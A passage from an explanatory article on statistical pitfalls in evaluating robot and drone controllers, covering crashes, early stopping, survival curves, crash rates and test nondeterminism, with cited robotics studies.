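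Crashes also make the performance average less certain. If a fraction q of n episodes crash and the errors of the others have a standard deviation s, then

standard error of the survivor-only average = s / √(n(1 − q))

With 64 survivors instead of 100, the standard error is 25% larger. B's average in gusts comes from four flights instead of 40, so its standard error is about three times as large. The table therefore gives the number of flights beside every average.

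### Stopping a test early

Testers with expensive hardware would like to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But if they run an ordinary 5% test after every flight and stop at the first significant result, they will raise false alarms far more than 5% of the time, because each test is another chance to get a significant result by luck.

The method of Snyder and colleagues allows a look after every pair of runs. It works like a series of bets that the new controller is better than the old one. The tester's stake X starts at 1, and each pair of runs changes it:

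new X = old X × (1 + ξ × (r₁ − r₀))

Here r₁ and r₀ are the new and old controllers' scores, both between 0 and 1. The bet size ξ is also between 0 and 1, and the tester has to set it before seeing the pair. If the new controller is no better, X doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore stop when X reaches 20 and keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

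Suppose a flight by A or B scores 1 if the drone survives and 0 if it crashes, and ξ is always 0.5. Each start on which only B crashes multiplies X by 1.5, and each start that both survive leaves X unchanged. X passes 20 after eight such crashes. If the starts come in random order, this should take about 22 starts instead of 100.

Snyder and colleagues tried the method on five simulated robot-arm tasks with a budget of 2,000 runs. It used 598 runs when the score gave partial credit for unfinished tasks, while the best method for success-or-failure scores used 1,280. On five tasks with real robots and a budget of 500 runs, the two methods used 286 and 376 runs, respectively.

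Stopping early saves flights but can leave too few to estimate the crash rate precisely. One of the simulated comparisons ended after 10 runs per controller, and 10 runs without a crash would still be consistent with a crash rate of up to 26%. After 22 starts, B would probably have about one surviving flight in gusts, far too few to estimate its error there. A Wilson interval can also mislead after an early stop, because it assumes the tester fixed the number of flights in advance.

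A tester who cares about both performance and crash rate should therefore set a minimum number of episodes. They also need a separate test for each measure, because the method compares one score at a time. Waiting for X to reach 40 in each test keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

### When the crashes happen

Two controllers with the same crash rate on short flights can have very different crash rates on longer ones. Suppose controllers G and H each crash on 20 of 100 one-minute flights. G's crashes all happen during take-off, in the first few seconds, while H crashes at a steady rate throughout. On ten-minute flights, G would presumably still complete about 80%, while H would complete only about 11% (0.8¹⁰).

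A plot of the share of episodes still running against time shows the difference clearly. G's curve drops to 80% almost at once and then stays flat, while H's falls steadily, so an engineer would know to work on G's take-off. A reader could also check whether an average taken up to the crash covers mostly the easy opening of each flight.

Some episodes may end early for reasons that have nothing to do with the controller, such as a lost radio link. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard method in medical research, uses these episodes for as long as they lasted:

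S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ)

S(t) is the estimated share of episodes that would still be running at time t, dᵢ is the number of crashes at the i-th crash time, and nᵢ is the number still running just before it. The product covers all crash times up to t. Suppose 20 of 100 flights lose their link after 10 seconds, and 8 of the remaining 80 crash at 20 seconds. The estimated share is 1 − 8/80, or 90%. Treating the lost flights as survivors would give 92%, and treating them as crashes would give 72%. The estimate is too high if the link tends to fail when a drone is already tumbling.

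The horizontal axis can also show the strength of a disturbance instead of time. Banuş and colleagues plot survival against the strength of a push, measured by the sudden change in the robot's speed. They test six directions and ten strengths from 0.5 to 5 m/s, with 100 episodes for each combination and controller. They compare a classical controller with a new one in which a learned network adjusts the robot's footholds, gait and body movement.

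They summarise each curve by the push at which survival falls to 50%. For pushes to the left, this threshold is 2.26 m/s for the classical controller and 4.19 m/s for the new one. The new controller still survives 70.3% of episodes at the strongest backward push, so they report that its threshold for backward pushes lies beyond the tested range.

On average across all 60 combinations, the new controller survives 77.3% of episodes and the classical one 50.4%. Banuş and colleagues treat these averages as secondary because they depend on which pushes the tester includes. The new controller survived every push of up to 2 m/s, so its average would have been 100% if the test had included only those pushes.

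They measure speed and mechanical effort in separate runs without a push. Every controller survives these runs, so crashes cannot distort the averages. But the averages don't cover how well the robot walks after a push.

### Crashes per hour or per kilometre

Crash rates per episode are not comparable between tests with different episode lengths. Suppose one controller crashes on 5 of 100 half-minute flights and a second crashes on 20 of 100 five-minute flights. Dividing each controller's crashes by its total flight time, including flights that ended in a crash, gives a fairer comparison. If crashes come halfway through a flight on average, the total flight times are about 49 minutes and 7.5 hours. The second controller crashes four times as often per flight, but it crashes 2.7 times per hour, compared with 6.2 for the first.

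The rule of three also applies to these rates, so a controller that flies for T hours without crashing could still have a crash rate of up to about 3/T per hour. If the flights of A and B were each planned to last a minute, A flew for 100 minutes without a crash, and its rate could still be as high as 1.8 per hour. B's rate is uncertain because of the blank in the table. Its 36 crashes happened over 64 to 100 minutes of flying, so it crashed between 22 and 34 times per hour.

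An hourly rate is a good summary only if the danger stays about the same throughout a flight. G crashes about 15 times per hour on one-minute flights and would crash about 1.5 times per hour on ten-minute flights, because the longer flights add safe minutes after each take-off. Crashes per take-off would describe G better.

Crashes per kilometre is usually a better measure than crashes per hour for a vehicle that has to get somewhere. A delivery robot can lower its crashes per hour, but not per kilometre, by waiting at the kerb. For a drone that hovers over one spot, crashes per hour makes more sense.

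### Why the performance rows still matter

The performance rows are necessary because the controller that fails least often may not perform best on other measures. *RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025) compared six controllers on eight simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. The controller with the highest success rate on a task came first in only 34 of 104 comparisons on other measures, such as smoothness, path length and collisions. If success were unrelated to those measures, that controller would come first about 17 times, so the connection is weak. Several of the measures overlap heavily, so the 104 comparisons are not independent.

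In the box-packing task, the controller π0.5 succeeded in 54% of attempts and ACT in 48%, a difference well within the margin of error. ACT's average path was much shorter, at 1.7 m compared with 4.6 m for π0.5. That difference matters when choosing between them, but the averages include failed attempts, and ACT's may be short partly because the arms barely moved in some of those. Reporting the average path length over successful attempts, along with the number of successes, would help show whether ACT takes shorter paths when it succeeds.

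Completion times have the same problem, as *RoboAware* warns in the captions of its timing tables. In its trial of 17 existing controllers on four tasks, StarVLA had the shortest average run, at 200 steps, while most of the others used all 720. But StarVLA's runs were short because they ended early, and it completed none of the tasks. The tables therefore also list times for successful runs only, with a dash where there were none.

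### Errors that more episodes do not remove

A 95% interval accounts for random variation between episodes but not for faults in the test itself. Lyu and colleagues found that the published test software for their benchmark did not fully clear its memory between episodes, so the robot could begin an episode with its last command from the previous one. Fixing this changed some results by several percentage points. Running more episodes with the faulty software would have narrowed the interval without correcting the error.

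They also found that repeating an identical test can change the collision rate. Three tests of one unchanged network on the same 1,380 episodes gave collision rates of 14.1%, 13.5% and 12.8%, and another pair of identical tests differed by 1.4 percentage points. The graphics processor does not repeat its calculations exactly, so the robot's commands differ slightly between tests and its paths gradually drift apart. Between two such tests, about one episode in ten switched between collision and no collision.

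This variation is random, so more episodes or repeated tests would average it out. If about 131 of 1,380 outcomes switch, with either direction equally likely, the collision rate will usually move by no more than 1.6 points, which fits the observed gaps. Someone who tests each controller only once could therefore mistake a one-point difference for an improvement. Lyu and colleagues guarded against this by also comparing identical controllers with each other. A safety add-on they tested lowered the collision rate by 3.8 points, while the identical pairs differed by 0.3 points on average.

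Testing one network in more episodes also doesn't show how a second training run would turn out. Banuş and colleagues trained three networks with an existing recipe for walking robots and tested each in 6,000 episodes with pushes. The average survival rate was 54%, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points between networks. Chance variation between test episodes accounts for less than one point of that. Evaluating the recipe rather than one network therefore requires training several networks.

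Simulation makes it easy to run more episodes, but those episodes can only include crashes that can happen in the simulator. Bahnam and colleagues ran each of their racing networks 100 times in simulation, and about 90% of the runs succeeded. The results varied more on the real drone.

| Real flights | Crashes or other failures | 95% interval | Reported causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network M23, 43 flights | 5 | 5% to 24% | mostly development or hardware problems |
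| Network M17, 7 flights | 2 | 8% to 64% | accelerometer pushed past its limit |
| Recorded flights with camera interference, 10 | 2 | 6% to 51% | lost or corrupted camera images |

M17 turned so hard that the accelerometer reached its limit of 16 g. The false readings corrupted the drone's position estimate, and the drone crashed. After the team corrected for this, M17 completed its remaining three flights, but three successes are compatible with any crash rate up to about 63%. The camera problem came from long cables that bent under high thrust and picked up interference from other parts.

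A crash rate of 10% lies within all three intervals, so the counts alone do not prove the simulation wrong. The causes of the crashes are better evidence, because the simulator does not model camera-based position errors accurately. A thousand more simulated runs would therefore probably not have revealed these crashes.

### When one controller is better on both counts

A crashes less often than B and has lower error, both on the shared starts and in each kind of weather. Before claiming this about a real pair, the tester has to check that both differences are larger than chance would explain. For crashes, the tester can use the paired test from the previous section. For tracking error, the tester can subtract one controller's error from the other's on each shared start and calculate an interval for the average difference.

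If the interval for the difference between two controllers includes zero, that does not establish a tie. Two controllers that each fly 50 times without a crash could have true crash rates several percentage points apart. It is more useful to decide beforehand how much worse a controller may be on one measure, such as one extra crash in 100 flights, and check whether the whole interval stays within that limit.

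The person-following robot of Lyu and colleagues shows both kinds of result. Their add-on slows the robot when a small network predicts a collision, changing fewer than 2% of the robot's commands. The table gives results for the setting where other people distract the robot.

| Version | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 41.4% | 11.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 44.0% | 13.8% |
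| After reinforcement learning, with the add-on | 46.0% | 9.8% |
| After reinforcement learning, slowed heavily at every step | 6.5% | 6.0% |

Reinforcement learning added about one collision for every extra success. The version with the add-on succeeds more often and collides less often than the version without it, and its collision rate was lower for all five networks the team trained. It also looks safer than the original network, with a collision rate 1.2 points lower, but two identical tests differed by at least that much, and the original figures come from a single network.

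The heavily slowed robot has the fewest collisions, so the add-on does not beat it on both measures. Choosing the slowed robot over the add-on would mean about ten fewer successes for each collision avoided. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a collision is for the person being followed, which the test did not measure.
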